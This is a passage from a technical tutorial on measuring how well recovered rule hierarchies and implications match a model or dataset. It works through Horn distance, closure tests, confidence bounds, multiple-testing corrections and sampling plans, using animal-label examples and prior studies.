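Qwen had better rules than Llama, even though Llama's entries were the most accurate. In another experiment, GPT-4o-mini filled in all 19,520 entries of a table with 122 diseases and 160 symptoms. Its entries were poor, with an F1 of 0.31, but 91% of the resulting rules held in the curated table, and they recovered 36% of its canonical basis. These results show that the accuracy of a table's entries, whether high or low, is a poor guide to the accuracy of its rules. All these models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

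### Counting attribute sets

In a 2018 follow-up study by Borchmann and colleagues, the algorithm could access the data only by querying an oracle about one implication at a time, as in attribute exploration. The oracle was a program that answered from the Zoo dataset, which describes 101 animals by features such as feathers, a backbone and the number of legs. The canonical basis for these data has 141 implications.

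| Tolerance | Rules found | Questions to the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 24 | 59,852 |
| 1/1,000 | 38 | 1,016,796 |
| 1/10,000 | 95 | 53,455,186 |

The numbers are large partly because the algorithm must find out whether a randomly drawn set is closed, which can take one question for every attribute outside the set. No human expert could answer even 60,000 questions. Ordinary attribute exploration would need at most 242 for the same data, because each answer either confirms one of the 141 rules or gives a new animal as a counterexample. The randomised method has an advantage when exploration would require exponentially many counterexamples. This can happen even if the basis is small, but it does not happen with the Zoo data.

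The 2018 study measures precision and recall over attribute sets instead of rules. Precision is the share of attribute sets for which everything the recovered rules add is correct. Recall is the share for which they add everything they should. The closure disagreement rate is the share of sets that fail at least one of these tests, because two closures are equal exactly when each contains the other. In the running example, dropping r2 leaves precision at 100% and lowers recall to 14/32, or 44%. Adding M → V lowers precision to 94% and leaves recall at 100%.

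On the Zoo data, the estimated precision was always 1. One run at a tolerance of 1/100 produced 24 rules, six of them false, but precision was still 1.00, with a recall of 0.92. One of the false rules was that every eight-legged animal breathes air and is a venomous predator with a tail, which is true of a scorpion but not an octopus.

Nearly all attribute sets describe impossible animals. A random set, for example, is likely to include several leg counts. If no item has all the attributes in a set, any conclusion about it is vacuously true, so the rules cannot lose precision on that set. Suppose a table has 28 attributes and 100 items with ten attributes each. Each item has 1,024 subsets, so at most 102,400 of the 268 million possible attribute sets, or about 0.04%, occur in any item. Even a rule set that was wrong about every real item would have a precision of at least 99.96%.

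Recall varies for the same reason. The true closure of an impossible combination is a contradiction, and the recovered rules count as complete only if they derive it. Recall therefore depends mainly on whether the rules detect impossible combinations, and a single missing rule can affect most of them at once. At a tolerance of 1/10, three runs on the Zoo data had recalls of 9%, 24% and 0%. The average over 1,000 runs was about 80%, so those three were unlucky, but they show how unstable recall is.

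Recall can be zero even when the Horn distance is small. Suppose that, under the rules, nearly every random set expands to all the attributes except one, when it should have led to a contradiction. These sets are then not closed in either hierarchy, so the Horn distance is small, although nearly every closure is wrong. The algorithm in these runs controlled only the Horn distance.

High recall can be just as misleading. In the same study, one run on a breast cancer dataset found 24 rules, all of them true, with a recall of 88% over attribute sets. The dataset's canonical basis has 10,739 rules, and at most 24 of those can follow from the 24 found. If 25 did, replacing those 25 with the 24 found would give a smaller basis, but no basis is smaller than the canonical one. Recall counted over rules was therefore at most about 0.2%.

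Blum and colleagues extracted rules from BERT models and also stopped once the rules classified a random batch of examples correctly, so they could expect a guarantee of the Horn-distance kind.

### Giving weight to combinations that occur

For sparse tables, the closure disagreement rate shares some of the weakness of the Horn distance. In the table with 100 items and 28 attributes, the rule set that makes every combination impossible is correct for all the combinations that never occur, so its closure disagreement rate is at most 0.04%. The measure detected the empty hierarchy in the airline table only because three quarters of the sets of regions occur in some airline's network.

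Bansal, Kailasam and Obiedkov address this in *Approximate Computation of Exact Association Rules* by weighting each attribute set by the number of items that have all its attributes, so sets that never occur get no weight. Either distance can use these weights.

They also counted how many of the recovered concepts were real. Their version of the algorithm returns only true rules, so its only error is adding false concepts. On the mushroom data, with closure disagreement as the criterion and a tolerance of 0.1, drawing attribute sets uniformly gave 95 of the 2,323 canonical rules. Among sets of the most common quarter of the attributes, only 0.04% of the concepts under those rules were real. Drawing sets by frequency gave 577 rules, and 14.5% of the concepts were real. On a chess dataset, the share rose from 69% to 100%. On census data it reached only 1.8%, so drawing sets by frequency does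 not guarantee a good hierarchy.

A rule whose premise no item satisfies does not affect the weighted distances, so they cannot detect a missing rule that two attributes never occur together. In one of Bansal and colleagues' artificial tables, all the true rules were of this kind, and frequency-based sampling found none of them.

The weighting also favours items with many attributes. A cocker spaniel in the running example has 32 subsets of attributes, and a rock has only one, the empty set. Each cocker spaniel therefore contributes 32 times as much weight as each rock.

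### Choosing a measure

The choice depends on what somebody wants to know about the recovered hierarchy:

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| How many categories are missing or invented? | The number of closed sets lost and gained; Horn distance adds the two and divides by the number of possible sets |
| Given some of an item's labels, do the rules fill in the right others? | Closure disagreement rate, preferably weighted by frequency |
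| Do they add wrong labels or omit right ones? | Precision and recall over attribute sets |
| How many confirmed statements are false, and how many true ones are missing? | Precision and recall over rules |
| How many items will contradict the hierarchy? | Violation rates |

For the first question, the raw counts are more informative than the Horn distance. "Six concepts kept, 19 lost and 38 invented" describes the second airline rule set much better than "11%".

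None of these figures can substitute for another. In the collection with 51 failing spaniels, only 0.51% of the items break any base rule, yet the Horn distance between the expert's nine concepts and the 15 in the exact lattice is 6/32, or 19%, and the closure disagreement rate is 13/32, or 41%. For the second airline rule set, 85% of the airlines break a rule, but the Horn distance is only 11%.

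Every measure in the table except violation rates needs a true hierarchy to compare against. The experiments had one because their datasets were complete. For a trained model, the nearest substitute is the exact lattice of the held-out items, where a single unusual photograph can add as many concepts as a breed of dog. A large distance from that lattice may therefore reflect a few exceptions rather than a bad set of rules.

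The unweighted measures also don't account for how often a category occurs, and none of the measures, weighted or unweighted, account for how much it matters. Losing the lizard's category {V} adds 1/32 to the Horn distance, and so does losing the poodle's category {D, F, V, M}, however many poodles the collection contains. If confusing a dog with a cat would be a serious mistake and confusing a dolphin with a lizard would not, someone has to build that difference into the measure by hand.

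## Accepting or rejecting implications one by one

Violation rates need only held-out items, so the simplest standard for a recovered hierarchy is a per-rule criterion, which each base rule must meet separately. Testing one rule takes four steps:

1. Choose the conditional or the overall violation rate, and set a limit for it.
2. Draw held-out items at random. For a conditional rate, draw only from the items that satisfy the premise.
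3. Count the violations.
4. Compute an upper confidence bound on the true rate, and accept the rule if the bound is below the limit.

The last step guards against a lucky sample. If d of n items break the rule, the 95% upper bound is the rate p at which d or fewer violations would have a probability of only 5%:

P(d or fewer violations) = Σ (n choose i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summing from i = 0 to d

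A rule whose true rate is at or above the limit then has at most a 5% chance of passing. The 95% confidence level describes the test's reliability, not the rule's own confidence.

| Base rule | Violations | Observed conditional rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1: S → D | 1 of 100 | 1% | 4.7% |
| r2: D → F,V | 10 of 1,000 | 1% | 1.7% |
| r3: F,V → M | 40 of 4,000 | 1% | 1.3% |

None of the three rules passes at a limit of 1%, because a rule's violation rate in the sample has to be far enough below the limit to show that its true rate is also below it. With 4,000 furred vertebrates, r3 could have had at most 29 violations and still passed.

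The formula gives the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, bound. Thulin (2013) explains in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* that exact intervals reach the stated reliability whatever the true rate is, while approximate intervals are shorter but reach it only on average. NIST, the US standards institute, warns in the handbook section *Confidence intervals* that the usual normal approximation may be inaccurate when failures or items are few. For r1, the normal approximation gives an upper bound of 2.6% instead of 4.7%. For a rule with no observed violations, it gives an upper bound of zero, even after a single item.

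The calculation also assumes that the items are drawn independently. Three hundred frames from one video of a spaniel provide an amount of evidence closer to that of one independent item than to that of 300.

### Why the test uses only premise items

Data miners often test instead whether a rule's premise and conclusion are associated at all. In *Controlling False Positives in Association Rule Mining*, Liu, Zhang and Wong (2011) calculate how likely such a strong association would be if the two sides were unrelated. This test is too weak for a hierarchy. If 60 of 100 spaniels were dogs in a collection where only 10% of items are dogs, r1 would easily pass but would be wrong for 40% of spaniels. Liu and colleagues recommend combining the significance test with a minimum confidence chosen by an expert in the subject.

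Each rule here only has to meet its own limit, so the right evidence is the items where its premise holds. *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery* (2017) advises against testing a rule only on those items, because results for rules with different premises are then not comparable. This advice makes sense for ranking rules by the strength of a statistical dependency, but such a ranking can favor a rule with more exceptions. In the tutorial's example, the conclusion is true in 50 of 100 rows. One rule applies to 30 rows and has no exceptions, and another applies to 60 and has ten. Fisher's exact test, which uses all the rows, ranks the second rule higher, although it fails one time in six.

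### When no item breaks the rule

With no violations, the formula reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Certifying a conditional rate below 1% requires n to be at least 299, the smallest value for which 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

| Premise items, none of which breaks the rule | 95% upper bound on the conditional rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

*A modified rule of three for the one-sided binomial confidence interval* (Turpin, Patin and colleagues, 2023) discusses a common shortcut for estimating the upper limit on a failure rate when no item has failed, which is to divide 3 by the number of items. The shortcut works well for 299 items, but for five it gives 60% instead of 45%. Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3* fixes the limit and calculates the confidence instead. For a limit of 1%, 100 items without a failure give 63% confidence, 200 give 86%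 and 300 give 95%.

Spaniels make up 1% of the running example's collection, so finding 299 of them takes about 29,900 random items. Finding 299 dogs takes about 2,990, and finding 299 furred vertebrates takes about 750. The rarest category therefore largely determines how much work the whole procedure takes, unless somebody can search for its members directly without favouring easy cases.

### Setting the limit

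The limit should depend on how much error is tolerable in the conclusions people will draw from the hierarchy. Suppose the longest derivation uses five distinct rules, and a derived implication may fail on at most 1% of all items. By the sum bound, it is enough to limit each rule's violations to 0.2% of all items. A random sample of 1,497 items with no violations certifies that limit for one rule.

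If all five rules pass at the 5% level, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the derived implication's violation rate is at most 1%. If that rate exceeded 1%, at least one rule's rate would have to exceed 0.2%, and that rule would have at most a 5% chance of passing. This argument works only if the limits were fixed before anyone counted violations. Adding up five upper bounds computed from the data requires all five to be correct at once, so each bound needs 99% confidence for the sum to have 95%.

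The shares need not be equal. Any set of limits will do, provided that the limits along each derivation add up to no more than the tolerated error. Suppose 12 breeds each have a rule of their own ("spaniels are dogs", "poodles are dogs") and then share the same four rules. Halving the limit for the shared rules leaves three times as much for each breed's own rule:

| Limits on the overall rate | Shared rules (4) | Breed rules (12) | Items needed, with a separate sample per rule |
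|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.2% | 0.2% | 23,952 |
| Tighter for shared rules | 0.1% | 0.6% | 17,956 |

Four rules now need larger samples and twelve need smaller ones, so the total sample size falls by a quarter. If a single random sample is used for all 16 rules, however, the tighter limits increase its size from 1,497 items to 2,995. The tighter limits may still be worthwhile, because they allow the breed rules to be less accurate without endangering any conclusion.

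Limits on conditional rates must also allow for the size of each category. An overall limit of 0.2% corresponds to a conditional rate of 20% for r1, 2% for r2 and 0.5% for r3. A single conditional limit for all three would be needlessly strict for spaniels or too lax for furred vertebrates.

The difference grows when the conclusion itself concerns a rare category. Suppose S → M may fail for at most 5% of spaniels, and each base rule gets a third of that allowance:

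| Rule | Size of its premise relative to spaniels | Conditional limit | Premise items needed with no violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | 1 | 1.67% | 179 |
| r2 | 10 | 0.17% | 1,796 |
| r3 | 40 | 0.042% | 7,189 |

Each of these tests needs about 18,000 random items, but all three can use the same items. Testing S → M directly needs only 59 spaniels, which takes about 5,900 random items to find. Error budgets therefore work best for conclusions about all items or about large categories.

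### Testing 60 rules

A larger hierarchy might have 60 base rules. With so many tests, some bad rules could pass by chance. The usual remedy is to make each test stricter, but whether that is necessary depends on the claim being made.

Suppose someone claims that all 60 rules are below their limits and will withdraw the claim if any rule fails its test. Each rule can then be tested at the ordinary 5% level. Berger (1980) proved this in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* for manufactured products that must meet several standards at once, such as upholstery fabric with requirements for strength, colourfastness and flammability. If the claim is false, at least one rule is at or above its limit, and that rule passes its test with probability at most 5%. Requiring the other rules to pass as well cannot raise this probability, even if the tests are not independent. Statisticians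 call this method an intersection-union test.

The chance that every rule passes is close to 5% when one rule is exactly at its limit and all the others are very good. It is usually far smaller when many rules are bad.

Clinical trials use the same principle when a drug must succeed on every primary outcome, but it doesn't protect against biased selection of patients. In *The impact of allocation bias on test decisions in clinical trials*, Schoenen, Heussen and colleagues (2024) simulated researchers who guessed which group the next patient would join and chose a patient likely to favour the drug. False positives exceeded the intended level, even though the test required success on every outcome. Choosing clear, well-lit photographs for the held-out items would undermine tests of base rules in a similar way.

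Discarding the rules that fail and vouching for the rest does require a correction. If all 60 rules are bad, each with a true error rate of 1%, about three will still pass the 299-item test by luck and be kept. The chance that at least one passes is 95%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each bad rule then has at most a 0.083% chance of passing, so the chance that any of them passes is at most 5%. With no violations allowed, each rule now needs 706 premise items instead of 299. For r1, that means about 70,600 random items.

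Other corrections are less strict when most rules have strong evidence. Hochberg's method accepts all 60 rules if the one with the weakest evidence passes at 5%. If that rule fails, the method accepts the other 59 if they all pass at 2.5%. Otherwise, it sets aside the next weakest and accepts the remaining 58 if they all pass at 1.67%, and so on. The method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni but requires the tests to be independent or to have certain kinds of positive dependence. Drawing a separate sample for each rule makes the tests independent.

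The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of bad rules among those accepted. It finds the largest k for which the rule with the k-th strongest evidence passes at 5% × k/60, then accepts that rule and all those with stronger evidence. Its assumptions about dependence are similar to those of Hochberg's method.

The table shows how many premise items each rule needs if some rules have no violations and all the others clearly fail:

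| Rules with no violations | Bonferroni | Hochberg | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 706 | 299 | 299 |
| 59 | 706 | 368 | 300 |
| 30 | 706 | 640 | 368 |
| 1 | 706 | 706 | 706 |

A sample of 299 per rule is enough only if every rule passes, and nobody knows beforehand how many will fail. Under Hochberg's method, a sample of 408 per rule is enough even if two rules fail.

The Benjamini–Hochberg figures are lower because the procedure gives a weaker guarantee. If it accepts 40 rules at a false discovery rate of 5%, two of them might typically be bad, and a particular run could contain more. The tutorial on pattern discovery recommends the stricter guarantee when false discoveries are intolerable, and the false discovery rate for exploratory work. Liu and colleagues prefer the false discovery rate for rule mining because, they say, a follow-up study can remove the errors. It would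 suit a first screening of candidate rules that the expert will examine again, but it is less suitable for the final rules of a hierarchy, because one bad rule near the top can affect nearly every derivation below it.

### How strict tests reject good rules

Suppose all 60 rules are good, and each truly fails on 0.1% of the items it applies to, a tenth of the limit. The chance that a rule gets through 299 items without a violation is 0.999²⁹⁹, or 74%. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 60 rules pass is about 2 in 100 million, so the procedure would almost certainly reject the set. Under the Bonferroni correction, each rule has only a 49% chance of passing, so someone who kept only the rules that passed would lose about half of the 60.

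*Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, describes the same problem on a smaller scale. If a drug works on two independent outcomes and the trial has an 80% chance of detecting each effect, it has only a 64% chance of detecting both. The guidance rules out loosening the individual tests, since that would weaken the evidence for each outcome. It recommends a larger sample, with about a 90% chance of success on each. Each of the 60 good rules would need a 99.6% chance of passing to give an 80% chance that all of them pass.

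Larger samples help if the test allows a few violations. Each plan below still gives a rule with a true rate of 1% at most a 5% chance of passing:

| Violations allowed | Premise items per rule | Chance that one good rule passes | Chance that all 60 pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | about 0.000002% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 628 | 97.4% | 21% |
| 3 | 773 | 99.2% | 62% |
| 4 | 913 | 99.8% | 86% |

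Tripling the sample turns near-certain rejection into probable acceptance, with no loss of protection against bad rules.

Quality inspectors have designed plans of this kind for decades. They specify a good rate and the chance of rejecting a product that has it, which they call the producer's risk. They also specify a bad rate and the chance of accepting a product that has it, the consumer's risk. As NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* explains, these two requirements determine the sample size n and the number of allowed failures c:

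- P(c or fewer violations at the good rate) = 1 − producer's risk
- P(c or fewer violations at the bad rate) = consumer's risk

Because n and c are whole numbers, one usually looks for the smallest plan that does at least as well as both equations require. For a rule, the producer's risk is the chance of losing a good implication, and the consumer's risk is the chance of keeping a bad one. Reporting only the 5% consumer's risk leaves out the producer's risk, which is 26% per rule for the zero-violation test.

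The closer the good rate is to the bad rate, the more items you need to tell them apart. In an example from the textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans*, lowering the bad rate from 15% to 8%, with the good rate at 5%, raises the required sample from 51 to 226 items out of a batch of 500. For a rule with a true rate of 0.5% and a limit of 1%, keeping both risks at 5% requires about 3,140 premise items, with up to 22 violations allowed.

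Starting with 299 items and collecting more only if one of them breaks the rule raises the chance of wrongly accepting the rule. Suppose someone finds a single violation in the first 299 items, tests another 174 to reach the 473 in the table, and accepts the rule if none of those breaks it. A rule with a true violation rate of 1% then has two ways to pass, and its total chance of passing is 7.6% rather than 5%.

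A double sampling plan specifies in advance when to take a second sample. In an example from the same chapter, the inspector examines 88 items from a batch of 1,000, accepts the batch if at most one is defective, and rejects it if four or more are. If two or three are defective, the inspector examines another 88 and accepts the batch if the two samples contain at most four defective items in total. This plan accepts batches with 5% defective items about 8% of the time, as does a single sample of 134 with three defective items allowed. The double plan needs fewer items on average, especially when the batch is very good or very bad. The same approach could save a lot of work on rules like r1, for which premise items are scarce.

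### What individual tests detect and miss

When a rule fails its test, the expert knows which statement to reconsider and which items violate it. If r3 fails while r1 and r2 pass, the expert can examine the furred vertebrates that the model does not label mammals. Testing conditional rates also helps catch false rules about rare categories, since a rule such as "every spaniel is a cat" would fail on the first spaniel tested.

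But the tests cover only the base rules, and *Attribute Exploration with Multiple Contradicting Partial Experts* (2022) notes that the number of valid implications can be very large. An untested implication such as S → M could still fail for 51% of spaniels.

Testing rules one by one also fails to reveal missing rules. If the expert had never confirmed r2, r1 and r3 would get the same results as before, but the hierarchy would have 21 concepts instead of nine. An empty list of rules would pass because there would be nothing to test, and all 32 sets of attributes would count as concepts. In 2017, Borchmann and colleagues conjectured that there might be a deeper connection between how close a whole basis is to the truth and the confidence of individual implications.

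The outcome can also depend on the wording of the rules. Suppose the limit is 0.8% and the sample is large enough to measure the rates precisely. Rule r2 fails on 1% of dogs, so the test rejects it. But if r2 is split into D → F and D → V, the halves might fail on 0.6% and 0.4% of dogs and both pass, although the hierarchy is the same. Settling the wording before testing prevents people from splitting rules until they pass.

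The textbook form of the canonical basis, with full closures as conclusions, is better for these tests. Its three rules have the same premises as r1, r2 and r3, so testing them takes no more items, and a limit of 1% on each also covers S → M. However, reading errors will produce more false violations, because two of the conclusions are longer, and testing this form still can't reveal a rule that the expert never confirmed.

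## Testing the hierarchy as a whole

Sixty rules can each fail on only 1% of all items and still leave more than half the items in conflict with the hierarchy. A whole-structure criterion guards against this by setting one standard for the complete set of rules. The simplest such criterion limits the whole-hierarchy violation rate, the share of all items that break at least one base rule.

If each of the 60 rules fails on 1% of items, the share of items that break at least one rule depends on how the failures overlap. That share is 1% if the same items break every rule, 45% (1 − 0.99⁶⁰) if the failures are independent, and 60% if no item breaks more than one rule.

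The logic of the rules can narrow this range. Suppose the rules form a chain, with each conclusion serving as the next premise. An item that breaks one rule then lacks the premise of the next, so it cannot break both. It can break at most 30 of the 60 rules, so the lowest possible rate is 2%.

In the running example, an item that breaks r2 cannot break r1 or r3, for the same reason. An item can break both r1 and r3 if the model labels it a spaniel, furred and a vertebrate, but neither a dog nor a mammal. The single exception to r1 may therefore be one of the 40 exceptions to r3. This means 50 or 51 of the 10,000 items break a rule, so the whole-hierarchy violation rate is 0.50% or 0.51%.

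A random sample of items gives a direct estimate of the share that break at least one rule, however the rules depend on each other. An item breaks a base rule exactly when its labels do not form a closed set, so each item needs only that check. The exact confidence bound used for single rules then applies to the number of items that fail. If 51 of 10,000 random items break a rule, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 0.64%. If none of 299 does, the rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. These bounds need no correction for the number of rules, because there is only one test.

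The wording of the rules makes no difference either. Splitting r2 into two rules leaves the same nine sets closed, so the same items break a rule.

The rate also limits how often any derived implication can fail, because an item that breaks a derived implication must also break a base rule. If the 60 rules have a whole-hierarchy violation rate of 3%, no derived implication fails on more than 3% of all items, however long its derivation. But the limit is a share of all items, not just spaniels, so a rate of 0.51% still allows S → M to fail for 51% of spaniels.

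### Why an empty rule set passes

An empty rule set has a violation rate of zero, so it passes this test, just as it passes the tests of single rules. Deleting a rule can never raise the rate, and deleting r3 from the running example lowers it from as much as 0.51% to 0.11%. Choosing between hierarchies by this rate alone would therefore favour those that leave rules out, so the test needs to be paired with one that detects missing rules.

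Researchers who build ontologies (formal descriptions of categories and their relations) already treat the two problems separately. *Probably Approximately Correct Completion of Description Logic Knowledge Bases*, by Obiedkov, Sertkaya and Zolotukhin, distinguishes soundness from completeness. Earlier methods for tracing faulty statements address soundness, while the paper's own method addresses completeness.

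The share of a rule set's implications that are true can differ widely from the share of the reference basis they recover. Yang and Lee found that in one run, only 15% of Llama 3.2's checkable implications held, yet the accepted implications recovered 73% of the reference basis. The rules from GPT-4o-mini's table were mostly true but recovered only about a third of the basis.

### The closure test

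In 2018, Borchmann and colleagues described a test for both kinds of error. It relies on an oracle that always answers questions about implications correctly.

1. Draw a set of attributes, X.
2. Apply the recovered rules to X until they add nothing more. Call the result Y.
3. Ask whether every item with all of X also has all of Y. A counterexample means that the rules add too much.
4. For each attribute outside Y, ask whether every item with all of Y also has that attribute. A yes means that the rules add too little.

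If X passes step 3, its true closure contains all of Y. If X also passes step 4, Y is closed for the model as well as under the rules. The true closure is the smallest set containing X that is closed for the model, so it cannot extend beyond Y, and the two closures are equal.

The table applies the test to three versions of the running example, assuming for simplicity that the model always follows r1, r2 and r3.

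| Recovered rules | Set drawn | Closure under those rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1, r2, r3 | {D} | {D, F, V, M} | Passes; a poodle shows that "spaniel" does not belong in the closure |
| r1, r2, r3 and M → V | {M} | {V, M} | Fails step 3; the cartoon whale is a mammal but not a vertebrate |
| r1, r2 | {S} | {S, D, F, V} | Fails step 4; "mammal" is missing |

A simpler test checks only whether the drawn set itself is closed under the rules and whether it is closed for the model. This test controls the Horn distance but would miss the error in the last row, because {S} is closed in neither hierarchy. The closure test finds the error by moving from {S} to {S, D, F, V}, which is closed only when r3 is missing. The closure test therefore controls the closure disagreement rate.

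Step 4 can take many questions per draw. To reduce the number, Borchmann and colleagues suggest storing the counterexamples and confirmed implications and consulting them before asking again. Obiedkov and colleagues check whether the existing ontology settles a question before asking the expert.

They also assume the expert knows the domain perfectly. An expert who wrongly confirmed M → V about a trained model will probably confirm it again during the test. The answers should therefore come from the model's own labels on held-out items.

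### Using held-out items instead of an oracle

Unlike a yes from an oracle, which covers every item the model might receive, a yes from a table covers only the items in the table. This difference matters most in step 4, where a yes counts as evidence of a missing rule.

If few items have all the attributes in Y, the table will support rules that hold only by chance. Suppose the attributes also include "collar" and "outdoors", and the held-out items include only two spaniels with collars, both photographed outdoors. The table then supports the rule that every spaniel with a collar is outdoors.

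A check against the table can also fail to detect a rule that really is missing. Suppose the expert never confirmed r2. Ten of the 1,000 dogs break it, so a check that accepts only implications with no exceptions will not report r2 as missing.

Both problems require a limit on the conditional violation rate and a third possible answer, "undecided". An implication counts as missing if the upper confidence bound on its rate is below the limit, is rejected if the lower bound is above the limit, and is otherwise undecided. At a limit of 2%, r2 counts as missing in the data on dogs, because its upper bound is 1.7%. For the two spaniels with collars, the upper bound is 78%, so the answer is undecided.

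The share of undecided questions belongs in the results, because it can be large. In the Llama run, Yang and Lee could score only 98 of the 404 accepted implications, because the other 306 each used at least one attribute missing from their reference table.

With the same limit in step 3, the closure test checks derived implications as well as base rules. In the collection with 51 failing spaniels, drawing {S} gives a closure of all five attributes, and 51 of the 100 spaniels contradict it.

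Both steps miss some regularities because no implication can express them. For example, a model might label every pet either a dog or a cat, while "pet" implies neither label by itself. Blum and colleagues think a neural network's behaviour is unlikely to fit a set of implications exactly. At best, the recovered rules capture every implication the model follows.

### How many sets to draw

Suppose the rules are allowed to give the wrong closure for at most a share ε of the sets that could be drawn. For ε = 0.01, the test needs 299 draws at the 5% level, the same number as for a single rule. If no draw reveals a disagreement, the tester accepts the hierarchy. Otherwise, the rules are repaired and the test starts again.

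Every new round of testing gives a bad hierarchy another chance to pass by luck. If a bad version has a 5% chance of passing each round and ten successive versions are all bad, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Keeping the total risk at 5% requires dividing that 5% among the rounds, so each later round is limited to whatever remains after the earlier ones.

Borchmann and colleagues give half of the total risk δ to the first round, a quarter to the second, and δ/2ⁱ to the i-th. These shares never add up to more than δ, however many rounds there are. The number of draws in round i is:

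(1/ε)(i + ln(1/δ)), rounded up

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 400 draws in round 1 and 1,300 in round 10. Halving the permitted risk each round requires about (ln 2)/ε ≈ 69 more draws than the round before, which the formula rounds up to 100.

In learning theory, a hierarchy that passes is called "probably approximately correct". The procedure has at most a 5% chance of accepting a hierarchy that disagrees with the model on more than 1% of possible draws. This guarantee applies only to runs that end with a passed test. Blum and colleagues capped their runs on BERT models at 50, 100 or 200 rounds, so it would not apply to a run that stopped at the cap.

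Halving the risk each round is wasteful, as Yarullin and Obiedkov (2020) pointed out in *From Equivalence Queries to PAC Learning*. They give round i a share of δ/(i(i + 1)), which is δ/2, then δ/6, then δ/12. These shares also add up to no more than δ, but they shrink much more slowly, so the number of draws per round grows with the logarithm of i instead of with i itself.

| Round | Draws with halving | Draws with the improved shares |
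|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 368 |
| 10 | 1,300 | 766 |
| 60 | 6,300 | 1,115 |
| Total for 60 rounds | 201,000 | about 56,000 |

Yarullin and Obiedkov also proved that no other division of the risk makes the total grow more slowly. If the number of rounds is fixed beforehand, however, dividing the risk equally takes somewhat fewer draws. Ten rounds then need 528 draws each, or 5,280 in total, compared with 6,230 under the improved scheme.

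In an experiment on the yes-or-no features of the Zoo data, with a tolerance of 0.01, learning the rules took 248,305 questions with halving and between 19,905 and 45,836 with three versions of the improved scheme. Ordinary attribute exploration took 101. Sampling is therefore practical only when a program can read the answers from a table of labelled items.

These sample sizes apply when a single disagreement fails the round, a standard that is too strict for a hierarchy with exceptions. In the running example, 0.51% of items break a rule, which is about half the 1% limit. A random sample of 400 would still contain at least one of them 87% of the time, so the hierarchy would usually fail round 1. A sampling plan that allows a few violations avoids this, as it does for single rules, but it needs a larger sample. The risk of accepting a bad hierarchy in each round must then be that round's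 share of δ.

### Why repairs require new items

The calculation assumes that the rules were already settled when somebody drew the sample. Reusing the sample after a repair breaks this assumption.

Suppose eight of 400 held-out items break a rule, a rate of 2%, and someone repairs the hierarchy by admitting those eight combinations of labels as new concepts. The same 400 items now contain no violations, which would normally put the rate below 1% with 95% confidence. But if the eight items were isolated cases, new items will still break a rule nearly 2% of the time.

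Drawing new attribute sets does not solve the problem if the answers still come from the old items. Passing the test then shows only that the hierarchy agrees with the table of old items, and the repair may have been fitted to that table.

The safest method is to divide the held-out items among the rounds before looking at any of them. At ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the running example's 10,000 items are enough for 11 rounds with halving or 14 with the improved shares, if each draw is one item.

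Testers can validly reuse the same sample after repairing the hierarchy if they list all the possible repairs beforehand and the sample is large enough to cover them. Suppose the only permitted repair is to delete some of 60 rules, which allows 2⁶⁰ versions of the hierarchy. The required sample is (1/ε)(60 ln 2 + ln(1/δ)), or 4,459 items for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. With at least 95% probability, every version with a whole-hierarchy violation rate above 1% will then show at least one violation. Testers can therefore trust a result of zero violations even if they choose the version after seeing the data.

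### Where to draw from

Borchmann and colleagues proved in 2017 that the guarantee holds for any method of drawing attribute sets. It limits only the error measured under that same method, so the choice of method determines which mistakes count.

Three obvious ways to choose test cases are drawing attribute sets uniformly at random, drawing items as they occur in use, and drawing equal numbers of items with each label. Each method can pass a hierarchy that the other two would fail. The table gives the error rate each method would measure for three faulty hierarchies, using the closure test for attribute sets and the violation rate for items. The closure test here accepts any implication that fails for at most 2% of the items that satisfy its premise.

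| Fault in the hierarchy | Uniform attribute sets | Items in use | Equal numbers per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 51 failing spaniels | 38% | 0.51% | 11% |
| Thirty dog breeds, all wrongly described as cats | almost 0% | 10% | at least 86% |
| "Everything is a mammal" | 9% | over 50% | 2% |

With a limit of 5%, each hierarchy passes exactly one test.

The failing spaniels are hard to notice among the items in use because spaniels are rare. In a balanced sample, spaniels make up a fifth of the items, and half of those spaniels break a rule. Of the 32 possible attribute sets, 12 lead to unsupported conclusions, including every set that contains "spaniel" but not "mammal".

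The second hierarchy correctly states that no item belongs to two breeds, but it also wrongly states that every spaniel, poodle and other breed of dog is a cat. A uniformly random set of labels includes each breed with probability one half, so the chance that it includes fewer than two of the 30 breeds is about 3 in 100 million. The hierarchy therefore correctly rejects nearly every random set as impossible. The table assumes that dogs make up 10% of items in use and that each has a breed label, so every one of these dogs breaks a false rule. In the balanced sample, 30 of the 35 labels are breeds (the others are dog, cat, furred, vertebrate and mammal), so at least 86% of the items break a false rule.

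The third hierarchy adds a false rule with no premise to r1, r2 and r3, which have no exceptions here. An expert who was thinking only of animals might have confirmed the false rule. Half of the items in use are rocks and other things with none of the five labels, and they all break it. A sample balanced by label never includes these items. It does include fur coats and lizards, which also break the rule, but if they make up only 5% of furred items and 5% of vertebrates respectively, the average exception rate over the five labels is 2%. The closure test fails for three of the 32 label sets: the empty set, {F} and {V}.

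Mutually exclusive attributes like the breeds are common in real data. The full Zoo data has them in its leg counts and animal types, so Yarullin and Obiedkov conclude that a limit on Horn distance is meaningful there only if it is 0.5% or lower.

Ruling out impossible combinations first makes uniform sampling far more useful. Blum and colleagues described people by 26 yes-or-no attributes in four groups (period of birth, continent, occupation and gender) and allowed at most one attribute from each group. This reduced the number of attribute sets from about 67 million to 1,980.

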